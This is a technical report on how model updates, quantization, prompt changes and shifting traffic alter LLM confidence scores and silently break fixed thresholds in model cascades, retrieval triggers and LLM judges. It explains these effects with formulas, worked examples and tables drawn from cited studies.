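# How model updates, quantization and prompt changes shift confidence scores and break tuned thresholds

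## How a confidence threshold decides when to escalate or retrieve

A confidence threshold is a fixed number that a system built on a language model uses to decide whether to accept the model's answer. The system gives each answer a confidence score, which it treats as a sign of how likely the answer is to be right. If the score reaches the threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it does something more expensive. It may escalate the query, passing it to a stronger model or a person, or it may search a collection of documents and have the model try again with the results in its prompt.

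Systems use a small model first and escalate only its low-confidence answers mostly to save money and time. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) compared small and large models at marking student work for the education site Khan Academy. A thousand marking decisions cost $1.64 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and $9.49 with the larger Claude Opus 4.6. If Haiku gets most decisions right, and its confidence score can be used to identify the ones it gets wrong, there is little point in paying for Opus every time.

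Engineers find the threshold by experiment, using one model in one configuration. If someone later updates or compresses the model or rewords its prompt, the scores can change while the threshold stays the same. When that happens, the threshold is stale, but the system keeps running without any error message.

### One query through a cascade

A cascade is a chain of models, cheapest first, in which each model escalates the queries it is not confident about. Burleigh's cascade judged whether a high-school student, in a conversation with a chatbot, had shown an understanding of some mathematical idea. One decision runs like this:

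1. The system fills a prompt with the math problem, the student's answer, the conversation and one marking criterion, and sends it to Haiku.
2. Haiku writes a brief reason, a verdict of true or false, and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that its verdict is correct.
3. The system divides that number by 100 and compares it with the threshold, which for this pair of models is 0.77.
4. At 0.77 or above, Haiku's verdict stands. Below 0.77, Opus judges the same conversation from scratch, and its verdict replaces Haiku's.

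The threshold acts only in step 3, and it sees only one number. (Burleigh simulated the routing: both models judged all 2,100 decisions in advance, so that every possible threshold could be tried on the same data.)

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, write the rule in general form. For a query x with score s(x) and threshold t, escalate if s(x) < t. Every query pays for the small model and the escalated ones pay for the large model as well, so the average cost per query is

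c₁ + D · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two models and D is the escalation rate. Burleigh's Claude cascade escalates 7% of decisions. That gives 1.64 + 0.07 × 9.49, or about 2.30 dollars per thousand, roughly 76% less than Opus alone.

Cascades can have more than two models, each with its own threshold except the last, but the extra models seem to add little. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) optimized cascades from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks. The best two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points of accuracy, and allowing up to five models added at most another 0.43 points.

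### One query through a retrieval trigger

A retrieval trigger is a rule that starts a document search when the model's confidence is low. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) built a simple trigger around three commercial models. The model first writes a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the system keeps the provisional answer. If not, a search program uses the question as its query and returns up to five passages, and the same model answers again with those passages in its prompt. The system also retrieves passages if the model doesn't write a readable number.

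Retrieved passages can mislead a model as well as help it, so always retrieving is not necessarily safer. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, five Wikipedia passages for each of about 2,000 trivia questions. The passages turned a wrong answer into a right one on 14.7% of the questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 13.2%. A good trigger retrieves for the first group but not the second.

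A confidence trigger uses extra tokens because the model must answer once before there is a score to check. Sah and colleagues' system fetched 20% fewer passages than always retrieving, but the extra call raised its total token use 28% above that baseline. If the threshold sends nearly every query to retrieval, the system therefore makes the extra call but skips almost no retrievals.

Some triggers act mid-answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes several, including FLARE, which drafts the next sentence and retrieves if any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold. Rules that combine or scan many token scores respond differently to model updates, quantization and prompt changes, and this report covers them separately later.

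### Where the score comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The logarithm of the probability it gave the token it produced is called that token's log-probability, and many confidence scores are calculated directly from these values.

For a multiple-choice question the usual score is the largest option probability:

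s(x) = max over k of p(oₖ | x)

Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the options, and p(oₖ | x) is the probability the model gives to option k after reading the query x. If the model puts 0.70 on A, 0.20 on B, 0.06 on C and 0.04 on D, it answers A with a score of 0.70. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) uses a related trigger score, the gap between the top two options, which here would be 0.50.

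Free text has many tokens, so the system has to boil many probabilities down to one. The common choice is the length-normalized log-probability, the mean over the n tokens y₁, …, yₙ of the answer:

s(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of one token given the query and the tokens before it. Raising e to the power of this mean gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which Bouchard uses. For example, token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have a product of 0.405 and a geometric mean of 0.74.

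A plain sum of log-probabilities falls with every added token, so a threshold on the sum tends to escalate long answers whatever their quality. Dividing by n, the number of tokens, corrects for length, but Gupta and colleagues found that the resulting mean can over-correct and escalate short answers instead. The mean can also hide uncertainty about an important token, as when a model is nearly certain of the grammar in a sentence and unsure only of the name in it. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) avoid averaging. They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "Y" as the score.

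The other family is verbalized confidence, a number or phrase that the model writes when the prompt asks for one, as Haiku does in step 2 above. Its main advantage is that it works with any model. Burleigh notes that Anthropic does not expose log-probabilities to outside developers and that OpenAI withholds them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4. In July 2026, Sah and colleagues could not get usable log-probabilities from any of their three models.

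Scores from both families can cluster on a few values. Across Burleigh's 2,100 decisions, Haiku wrote only 13 distinct confidence values and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only three, all close to 100. Zellinger and Thomson found that GPT-4o mini, an older model, gave its chosen option a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. No threshold can separate answers that share a score, so a small change to the threshold may have no effect or may affect hundreds of queries at once.

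### Tuning the threshold

To tune a threshold, engineers need a labelled set, meaning queries with known correct answers. They run the model on the set, record each answer's score and whether the answer was right, and then sweep the cut-off from low to high. At each cut-off t they compute two quantities:

- the acceptance rate, the share of all answers with s(x) ≥ t (the escalation rate is the rest)
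- the accepted error rate, the share of those accepted answers that are wrong

When t is higher, the system accepts fewer answers, and the accepted ones are more reliable if the scores carry any information about correctness. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) shows the same trade-off for a retrieval trigger. As the rule for skipping retrieval loosens, more queries skip it, and the accuracy of their answers steadily falls.

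The right cut-off depends on the operator's goal. Bouchard states the two usual goals as constrained problems: minimize expected cost subject to quality of at least Q, or maximize expected quality subject to cost of at most B. An operator with an error target, such as no more than 5% wrong among accepted answers, takes the lowest cut-off that meets it. An operator who can escalate a fifth of the traffic sets the cut-off at the 20th percentile of the scores. This requires no labels, but without them the operator doesn't know how many errors get through. Dong and colleagues combine the two approaches. They try 41 quantiles of the scores as cut-offs on development questions, discard any that would require reading more passages than the budget allows, keep the most accurate of the rest, and apply it unchanged to new questions.

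Burleigh tested every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99 and scored quality with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human markers, corrected for chance. Burleigh then chose the cheapest cut-off whose kappa stayed within 0.02 of the large model's.

| Small and large model | Threshold | Escalation rate | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.77 | 7% | 0.802 | 0.819 |
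| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.80 | 47% | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 13% | 0.783 | 0.810 |

Thresholds of 0.77 and 0.80 are close, yet one escalates 7% of decisions and the other nearly half, because GPT-5.4 nano's confidence scores tend to be lower than its accuracy warrants. For the Gemini pair, no cut-off came within 0.02, so Burleigh used the one with the highest kappa instead.

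Burleigh picked these thresholds on the same decisions used to judge them, which can inflate the results. Choosing them on four-fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth gave nearly identical kappas, so the inflation was slight here, but Burleigh still advises using a separate labelled set in practice. That set need not be huge, since Zellinger and Thomson fitted their cascades on about 300 labelled examples per task.

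### Calibration and ranking quality

A score can be good in two quite different ways. Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Ranking quality is how well the scores place right answers above wrong ones. Suppose three models give the same four answers, two right and two wrong, with these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
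|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Model P is overconfident, with an average score of 0.875 when only half its answers are right. It still scores both correct answers above both wrong ones, so a threshold of 0.88 accepts only the correct two. Model Q ranks the answers in the same order, and its average score of 0.50 matches its accuracy. Model R's average also matches its accuracy, but any threshold accepts either all four of its answers or none.

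When Q replaces P in a running system, calibration improves and the ranking is as good as before, but nothing passes the 0.88 threshold. A change that alters the scores but keeps their order is called a scale shift, one of the kinds of shift the next section analyzes.

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its share of right answers, weighting each bin by its size. With all four answers in one bin, P has an ECE of 0.375, and Q and R have zero. The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. P and Q have an AUROC of 1.0, and R has 0.5, which is chance level.

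How well a threshold tuned on labelled data works depends mostly on the order of the scores. Dong and colleagues fitted a calibrator, a formula that converts raw scores into probabilities without changing their order, and then retuned the threshold on the new scale. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell sharply, but no decisions changed in any of the 50 combinations of setting and signal they checked. In the study by Sah and colleagues, the models were poorly calibrated, with ECEs between 0.43 and 0.53. Using their confidence to choose questions for retrieval still beat choosing the same number at random in 17 of 18 settings, though the average gain was a modest 0.024 in F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

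AUROC is also limited because it averages over all possible thresholds, while a system uses one, and it evaluates only the small model. Bouchard shows that a score with a high AUROC can still make a poor cascade if it mainly reflects how hard the question is for every model, because the large model also gets the escalated queries wrong.

Calibration matters when someone wants to set a threshold by reasoning instead of by sweeping. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) derives the best threshold for a perfectly calibrated small model as

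t = 1 − (r + λc)

where r is the large model's error rate, c its additional cost and λ the weight the operator puts on cost. Nothing in the formula refers to the small model, so the threshold could in principle survive a swap of small models, provided the new one is calibrated too and the fallback stays the same. The proviso is demanding. There is also a difficulty with r, because a cascade sends the large model the hard cases. On the decisions that Haiku escalated, Opus managed a kappa of 0.471, against 0.819 overall. An r measured on all queries would make escalation look better than it is.

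### What the number is fitted to

Several routine changes alter the scores while the threshold stays the same. Quantization stores a model's internal numbers in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and usually time but introduces small rounding errors throughout the model's computations. Zellinger and Thomson suspect it may be one cause of those probabilities of exactly 1.0. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, producing a new model with its own pattern of confidence scores. A prompt template is the fixed text around each query, with slots for the parts that vary. Burleigh's template has slots for the problem, the student's answer, the criterion and the conversation. It also contains the sentence that asks for a confidence, so editing the template can change the question that produces the score.

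Decoding settings, such as the temperature that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, affect which answer it gives and so which answer gets scored. The serving software, which runs the model on the hardware and groups requests together, computes every probability. Scores also depend on the queries. *C3* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a threshold set on English text can be too strict or too lax in another language, because the same model's scores are distributed differently there.

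Sah and colleagues tuned thresholds on validation data for two models that their provider listed as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and arrived at 1.0 for both. At that threshold, the first model retrieved documents for 98.5% of questions and the second for 62.8%. They conclude that the number "is not meaningful in isolation". A tuned threshold is specific to the whole configuration that produced its scores: the model version, precision, prompt, decoding settings and serving software.

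## What can shift: the scale, the ranking and the error rate

An update can break a tuned threshold in three ways. The scores can move up or down while the answers keep their order, which is a scale shift. The ranking can get worse, with more wrong answers scoring above right ones. Or the scores can stay where they were while the model gets more answers wrong. Updates often combine these changes, but it helps to tell them apart because a new threshold fully fixes only the scale shift.

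| Change | What happens | What a new cut-off can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scale shift | Scores move, but answers and their order stay the same | Restore the old behavior exactly |
| Loss of ranking quality | Right and wrong answers overlap more | Restore the acceptance rate or the accepted error rate, but usually not both |
| Change in accuracy at unchanged scores | The same scores go with more errors | Bring the accepted error rate back down by escalating more, provided labels reveal the problem |

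Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, give a simple model of how scales and rankings change. They studied language models that act as judges of research proposals, in pipelines that compare the judge's score with a threshold much as a cascade does. They write the score of an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) is the judge's assessment of x on several criteria, w is the weight on each criterion, b is an offset and g is a strictly increasing function. If an update changes only b, every item moves in the same direction and the order survives. If it changes the balance of the weights in w, some pairs of items trade places. No formula applied to the old scores can then recover the new ones, because two items with the same old score may now have different scores. If it flattens g, many different items end up with one score. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating after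 a change in b, rescoring everything after a change in w, and withholding the new judge if g has flattened.

Their model has no term for accuracy because a judge outputs only a score. The small model in a cascade also outputs an answer, which can change from right to wrong while the score stays the same.

### A scale shift, step by step

Suppose a small model answers two-option questions. Its confidence score is the larger of the two option probabilities, and the threshold is 0.80. Let d be the gap between the two options' logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. The score is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If an update multiplies every logit by 1.5, the same option still has the larger logit, so no answer changes. Larger gaps also remain larger than smaller ones, so the scores keep their order.

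The scores rise, however. A score of 0.80 requires a gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386. After the update, an old gap of 1.386/1.5 = 0.924 is enough, which used to give a score of 0.716. The 0.80 threshold now lets through everything that a 0.716 threshold would have before.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 queries, the system accepted 700 answers before the update, 35 of them wrong. Another 100 answers had scores between 0.716 and 0.80, and 24 of those were wrong, about as many as you would expect from an average score of 0.76. The system used to escalate these 100 queries, but it now accepts the small model's answers.

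An update can also do the opposite and flatten the scores, for example by dividing every logit by 1.5. An answer then needs an old score of at least 0.889 to pass the 0.80 threshold. Suppose 150 of the 700 accepted answers, 22 of them wrong, had old scores between 0.80 and 0.889. The system now escalates all 150.

| | Before | Logits × 1.5 | Logits ÷ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest old score that passes | 0.800 | 0.716 | 0.889 |
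| Accepted answers | 700 | 800 | 550 |
| Wrong among them | 35 | 59 | 13 |
| Accepted error rate | 5.0% | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| Escalation rate | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| Cost per thousand queries | $4.49 | $3.54 | $5.91 |

The costs use the Claude prices from Burleigh's cascade. Sharpened scores cut the cost by 21% but let through 24 more errors, so anyone reading only the cost report would think the update had helped. Flattened scores raise the cost by nearly a third without making the accepted answers worse.

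In both cases, the operator only has to change the threshold. A threshold of 0.889 after the sharpening, or 0.716 after the flattening, accepts exactly the original 700 answers. The operator can find this value without labels by running the same queries through the new version and choosing the cut-off that 70% of the answers pass.

Multiplying the logits preserves the ranking of answers by top score when each question has only two options, but it can change the ranking when there are three. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Multiplying the logits by 1.5 raises the first question's top score from 0.50 to 0.51 and the second's from 0.48 to 0.56, so the second answer now ranks above the first.

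Still, some real updates come close to a pure scale shift. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied guardrail probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or at least halved, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures ranking quality, changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison.

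Most of the damage came from the whole distribution of scores shifting and stretching. The new mean and spread accounted for the change in the flagging rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 comparisons, and in 77% of the 22 where the rate had really changed. A frozen threshold works the same way on a probe's score as on a confidence score, though the two kinds of score are different.

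Deliberate recalibration also shows that the scale of scores can change with almost no effect on their ranking. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Dong et al., 2026) applied a two-parameter rescaling to the logits of several models' predictions. This cut calibration error by a factor of 5 to 11 for four models without special training on the task, and no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.003.

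Other updates combine a scale shift with other changes. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as a judge, the new version scored a test set of 48 proposals 0.45 standard deviations lower but separated sound from flawed proposals almost as well as before, which looks like a scale shift. On a larger pool, however, the two versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the acceptance boundary. Recalibrating the scores reduced this to 19%, and no adjustment to the scale removed the remaining disagreement.

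### Loss of ranking quality

When the scores of right and wrong answers overlap more, retuning the threshold on the labelled set still finds the best available cut-off, but keeping the error rate among accepted answers at 5% means escalating more queries. If the scores carry no information, AUROC is 0.5 and the error rate among accepted answers is about the model's overall error rate at every cut-off. Raising the threshold then escalates more queries without making the accepted answers more accurate.

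*VX-One* (2026), a paper about a system for triaging network-security events, reports a similar case. The scores had an AUROC of 0.56, and the best order-preserving adjustment still left 26% of decisions wrong. Only a lookup table fitted to the same day's labels had a lower error rate, and it achieved this by reordering the scores, in effect relearning the answers from those labels.

Model updates can change which items rank highest. Zhang and Yang compared the proposals in the top 30% before and after three updates of open-weight judges. The new version replaced 37% of that group for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Part of this turnover is due to random sampling, which can change the top 30% even when the same version is run twice. The version change added 12 percentage points to that baseline for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

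The Gemma judge shows why recalibration can't undo reordering. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. This made it better at telling them apart, so reordering can be an improvement. But no single correction to the scores fits both groups, and an old threshold has no clear equivalent on the new scale.

### Saturation

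Saturation means that nearly all scores have the same value, usually the top of the scale. The ranking then consists mostly of ties. If 93% of answers score exactly 1.0, a threshold of 1.0 or below accepts at least 93% of them, and a threshold above 1.0 accepts none. No threshold would let an operator escalate 30% of queries.

In Zhang and Yang's study, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, though it still wrote a specific rationale for each one and listed its defects. The number of defects it listed separated good proposals from bad ones, which the previous version's count had failed to do. Rewording the prompt restored part of the lost spread in scores, and the same model's scores for a set of code reviews did not collapse in this way.

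Stated confidence is especially prone to clustering on a few values. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a model whose scores for its own answers took only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers, with almost all of them on a single value. At a threshold of 0.5, 91% of the wrong answers passed. On the same data, a score based on token log-probabilities let through 44% of the wrong answers while accepting 87% of the right ones, so the log-probabilities contained information about correctness that the stated scores lacked. Small models seem worst affected. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

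*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats saturation as a failure of validity, not calibration. A saturated score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for a threshold, like Model R's in the earlier example. Fixing this requires a different score or a different way of asking for one.

A large enough scale shift can cause saturation through rounding. If an update triples the logits of two answers that scored 0.97 and 0.99, their new scores are 0.99997 and 0.999999. They are still in the same order, but software that stores four decimal places records both as 1.0000.

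### What a comparison of score distributions can bound

An operator can compare the scores from before and after an update without any labels. Let F(t) be the share of scores below t. The acceptance rate at threshold t is 1 − F(t), so the size of its change is |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between the two sets of scores is the largest value this difference takes anywhere on the scale:

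D = max over t |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|

The acceptance rate therefore can't change by more than D at any threshold. In the example above, it changed by 10 percentage points at 0.80, so D must be at least 0.10. If an operator measures D = 0.03, the acceptance rate at every threshold is within three percentage points of its old value. This holds exactly for the queries measured and approximately for others. Two independent samples of 1,000 scores from the same distribution will have a D above 0.06 about one time in twenty.

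A large D is harder to interpret, because it measures the change in flagging rate at the worst-affected threshold, and the system may use a different one. Shire and Kim's KS test on their probes raised an alarm in nearly half of the cases where the flagging rate had stayed within a factor of two.

D limits how much the number of accepted answers can change, but not how many of them are wrong. In the earlier example, 35 of the 700 accepted answers were errors. If an update swaps the scores of 50 right answers above the threshold with those of 50 wrong answers below it, the distribution of scores is identical and D is zero, but the accepted answers now contain 85 errors, or 12.1%. D and the error rate are also the same as in that case if no scores change but 50 of the accepted answers go from right to wrong.

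Replaying the same queries through both versions gives the operator more information, because it shows which answers changed and which crossed the threshold. In the sharpened example, no answers changed and 100 newly passed. Without labels, though, the operator can't tell how many of those 100 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers could be anywhere from 4.4% to 16.9%. That range includes the true rate of 7.4%, but also rates slightly below the original 5%.

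*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) shows this limit in tests of detectors on decision models built from language models. When the tests changed how often each correct class occurred, the inputs and confidence scores stayed the same, and every detector based on confidence missed the shift. A simple statistical test on the mix of predicted classes caught it in 95 to 99% of cases. Shire and Kim also cite an anonymous 2026 manuscript, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, which shows that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be well calibrated after every possible update.

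Some systems keep a score's meaning fixed across versions without fresh labels for each release by choosing a less ambitious target, such as a fixed false alarm rate. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco for security detectors. Each release comes with its own conversion table, fitted so that a score of 0.5 always means one false alarm per thousand harmless inputs. Fitting the table requires only harmless inputs. Berlin points out that a detector that had stopped catching attacks would fit the same scale just as well, so the team judges detection quality separately. The equivalent in a cascade is to fix the acceptance rate, which controls spending but doesn't ensure that the accepted answers are correct.

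### Separating the model from the traffic

Scores in a running system also change because users start asking different questions. To separate the two causes, write A(m, q) for the acceptance rate of model m on queries q. The total change splits into two parts:

A(new, new) − A(old, old) = [A(new, old) − A(old, old)] + [A(new, new) − A(new, old)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the model by comparing two models on the same queries, and the second measures the effect of the traffic by comparing two sets of queries on the same model. Suppose the old model accepted 70% of last month's queries, and the new model accepts 80% of those same queries and 74% of this month's. The dashboard shows a rise of four points. The new model added ten points and harder traffic removed six, so the threshold is much more out of date than the dashboard suggests.

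The same formula works for the accepted error rate if the queries have labels. Measuring the traffic effect on the old model instead of the new one can give a different split, because the two models may respond differently to new kinds of query. Many models also give slightly different scores on a second run, so the operator should score the stored queries twice with the old version to see how much of the difference is noise.

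*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds a monitoring method on the first bracket. An AI judge repeatedly scores a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Changes in the product under test can't affect those items, so if the judge's scores on them drift from the human labels, the judge must have changed. In a test where Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through, the method attributed the drift to the judge in all 60 runs.

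### A change of input that kept the error rate

A study of video question answering shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold has failed. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short clips. The model saw up to 18 frames per clip and stated a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system accepted answers scoring at least 0.71. Ortiz then repeated the test with 6 frames per clip. The model, prompt and threshold stayed the same, so in the terms above, all of the change came from the traffic.

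The accepted error rate barely moved, from 9.4% to 9.3%, while the acceptance rate fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The threshold appears to have worked, since the questions got harder and the system answered fewer of them. Ortiz is more critical because average stated confidence dropped only from 0.832 to 0.804 with two-thirds of the frames gone, which suggests to Ortiz that the model's confidence doesn't reflect how little it has seen. But frames aren't the same as information, as Ortiz acknowledges, and the error rate over all valid answers rose by only about four points. A three-point fall in confidence is close to what that increase warrants.

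The steady average does hide a problem. Ortiz's results by type of question, with 100 questions in each, work out to these counts:

| Question type | Accepted, 18 frames | Wrong | Accepted, 6 frames | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 57 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Temporal | 53 | 9 | 40 | 3 |
| Descriptive | 81 | 6 | 81 | 11 |
| All | 191 | 18 | 161 | 15 |

On causal and temporal questions, the system accepted fewer answers and made fewer mistakes. On descriptive questions, such as who or what appears in the clip, it accepted just as many answers but got nearly twice as many wrong. The gains on the other questions cancelled out this loss. Five extra errors could be chance, but the pattern matters for any system whose mix of questions varies, because a larger share of descriptive questions would raise the overall error rate even if the model and clips stayed the same.

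### Why the failure is silent

The problem is older than language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) lists "undeclared consumers" as a form of technical debt. These are systems that use a model's output without its maintainers knowing, such as another team's routing code that applies a threshold to the model's scores. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019) describes a newly deployed model that moved the scores into a different range, so the researchers had to change the monitoring system's own alarm threshold. *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2021) adds that people often set production thresholds by hand, and that checking and updating them is slow and error-prone.

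The case for calling the failure silent rests on three premises:

1. Accuracy tests look only at the model's top answer.
2. The score remains a valid number between 0 and 1.
3. Nothing raises an exception, because accepting and escalating are both normal outcomes.

The first premise holds for ordinary benchmark tests. In the sharpened example, the model's answers don't change, so neither does its accuracy. Checks on ranking quality do no better. Shire and Kim tried a rule based on AUROC, which flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the rate at the frozen threshold had doubled or halved. A test that runs the whole cascade and grades its final answers could catch the problem, but it would have to be large. The 24 extra errors per thousand queries come to about seven in a test of 300, or fewer if the large model would also have answered some of those queries incorrectly.

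The second premise is true by construction for probabilities. A stated confidence can come back malformed, but systems usually handle that. Ortiz's system treats an unreadable reply as a refusal to answer, so a formatting error looks like low confidence. A valid number can also be uninformative. In *LiteSearch-VL* (2026), a judge model gave all 14,400 of its judgments a confidence of 2, the top of its scale, and every value parsed correctly. Many of those judgments were probably easy, but as the paper acknowledges, the field shows only that the pipeline is running.

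The third premise is right about exceptions, but a fault can show up in other ways. Flattened scores send more work to an expensive model or a human review team, and somebody will notice the bill or the backlog. Sharpened scores lower the escalation rate, from 30% to 20% in the example. Any operator who logs that rate can see the drop, but it is easy to mistake for an improvement.

A scale shift is therefore visible to anyone who monitors the acceptance rate, which takes almost no effort to log. If accuracy falls while the scores stay the same, the acceptance rate won't change, but an ordinary accuracy test can catch the loss. The swap of 50 right answers for 50 wrong ones is the hardest case to catch. It changes neither overall accuracy nor the distribution of scores, so it only shows up when someone checks which of the accepted answers are correct.

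## Retrieval triggers and other thresholds on many tokens

For free text, the effect of a model change on the threshold depends on how the system combines the token probabilities into one score. Some methods turn a tiny change in those probabilities into a large change in how often the system searches, while others hide changes that matter.

### How the combination rule changes a shift

If every token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.90, an update could lower the probability of one token, such as a surname, to 0.30, or lower the probability of every token by 2%, to 0.882.

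| Rule | Before | One token falls to 0.30 | Every token falls to 0.882 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Mean (geometric) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Sum of logs, as a product | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| First token only | 0.90 | 0.90, unless the surname comes first | 0.88 |

The minimum reflects the doubtful surname, but it depends entirely on the least likely token, so it is sensitive to any change in how often such tokens occur. The mean includes the other 19 tokens, which reduces the surname's effect. In a 100-token answer, the surname would lower the mean only from 0.90 to 0.89.

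The sum of log-probabilities moves furthest, but this doesn't matter if all answers have the same length, because a threshold on the sum is then equivalent to one on the mean. If lengths vary, a 2% fall in every token's probability lowers the sum by 0.4 for a 20-token answer and by 2.0 for a 100-token answer. Even this uniform change can damage the ranking, because long answers can drop below short ones they used to outrank. A new model version that writes longer answers will also have lower sums, even if its per-token probabilities are similar.

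A first-token score measures the model's confidence in only the first token of its answer. If an update makes the model start with "The" instead of a name, the score now measures its confidence in "The".

Other rules use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

High entropy means low confidence, so these triggers fire when entropy rises above a threshold. Entropy also depends on the probabilities of tokens the model didn't choose. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.5. If a single alternative has the other half, the entropy is 0.69, but if 100 alternatives share it equally, the entropy is 3.0. An update that redistributes probability among the alternatives can therefore change the entropy without changing the log-probability of the answer.

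Systems usually combine entropy over a window of tokens. *L-RAG* (2026) averages it over the first tokens of the answer and searches if the average is too high. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) argues that waiting for one low-confidence token starts the search too late. It instead follows the trend in entropy, smoothed to limit the effect of outliers. A rule that used only the direction of the trend would not be affected by a model update that raised every token's entropy by the same amount.

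No simple rule for combining token probabilities into one score is best on every task. Gupta and colleagues compared several on cascades of FLAN-T5, a family of small, older models, using the area under the curve of quality against escalation rate. On Swahili questions, the sum did 9.7% better than random escalation and the mean 5.2% worse. On TriviaQA, the sum and the minimum both did 13% worse than random, and the mean did 3.6% better. They then trained a small network to combine several quantiles of the token probabilities, which was the most consistent method. But the network has many more parameters fitted to one model's probabilities than a single threshold does, so an update can make more of them wrong.

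### FLARE: a search for one uncertain token

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which applies a minimum rule to each sentence of a long answer:

1. The system searches with the user's question, and the model writes the first sentence with the results in its prompt.
2. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved documents.
3. The system compares the probability of every token in the draft with a threshold θ. If all of them reach θ, it keeps the draft.
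4. If any token falls short, the system turns the draft into a search query.
5. The model rewrites the sentence with the new documents in its prompt, and the system returns to step 2 for the next one.

The system never searches after the first sentence when θ = 0, and it searches for every sentence when θ = 1. The method assumes that a low probability usually means the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

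Step 4 uses another threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the model drafts a sentence saying that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching for the whole sentence might find pages about the wrong university. FLARE can avoid this by deleting tokens with a probability below a cut-off β from the query, or by having a model write a question about the doubtful phrase. On a set of multi-step questions, deleting tokens below 0.4 gave 51.0% correct answers, against 48.8% when the query was the full draft. An update that raises the model's probabilities would therefore cause fewer drafts to trigger a search and leave more of the wrong words in the remaining queries.

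Jiang and colleagues chose the threshold θ separately for each task, using development data. They used 0.8 for three tasks and 0.4 for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. The best threshold therefore depended on the task. They tested only one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so their results don't show how the best threshold varies between models.

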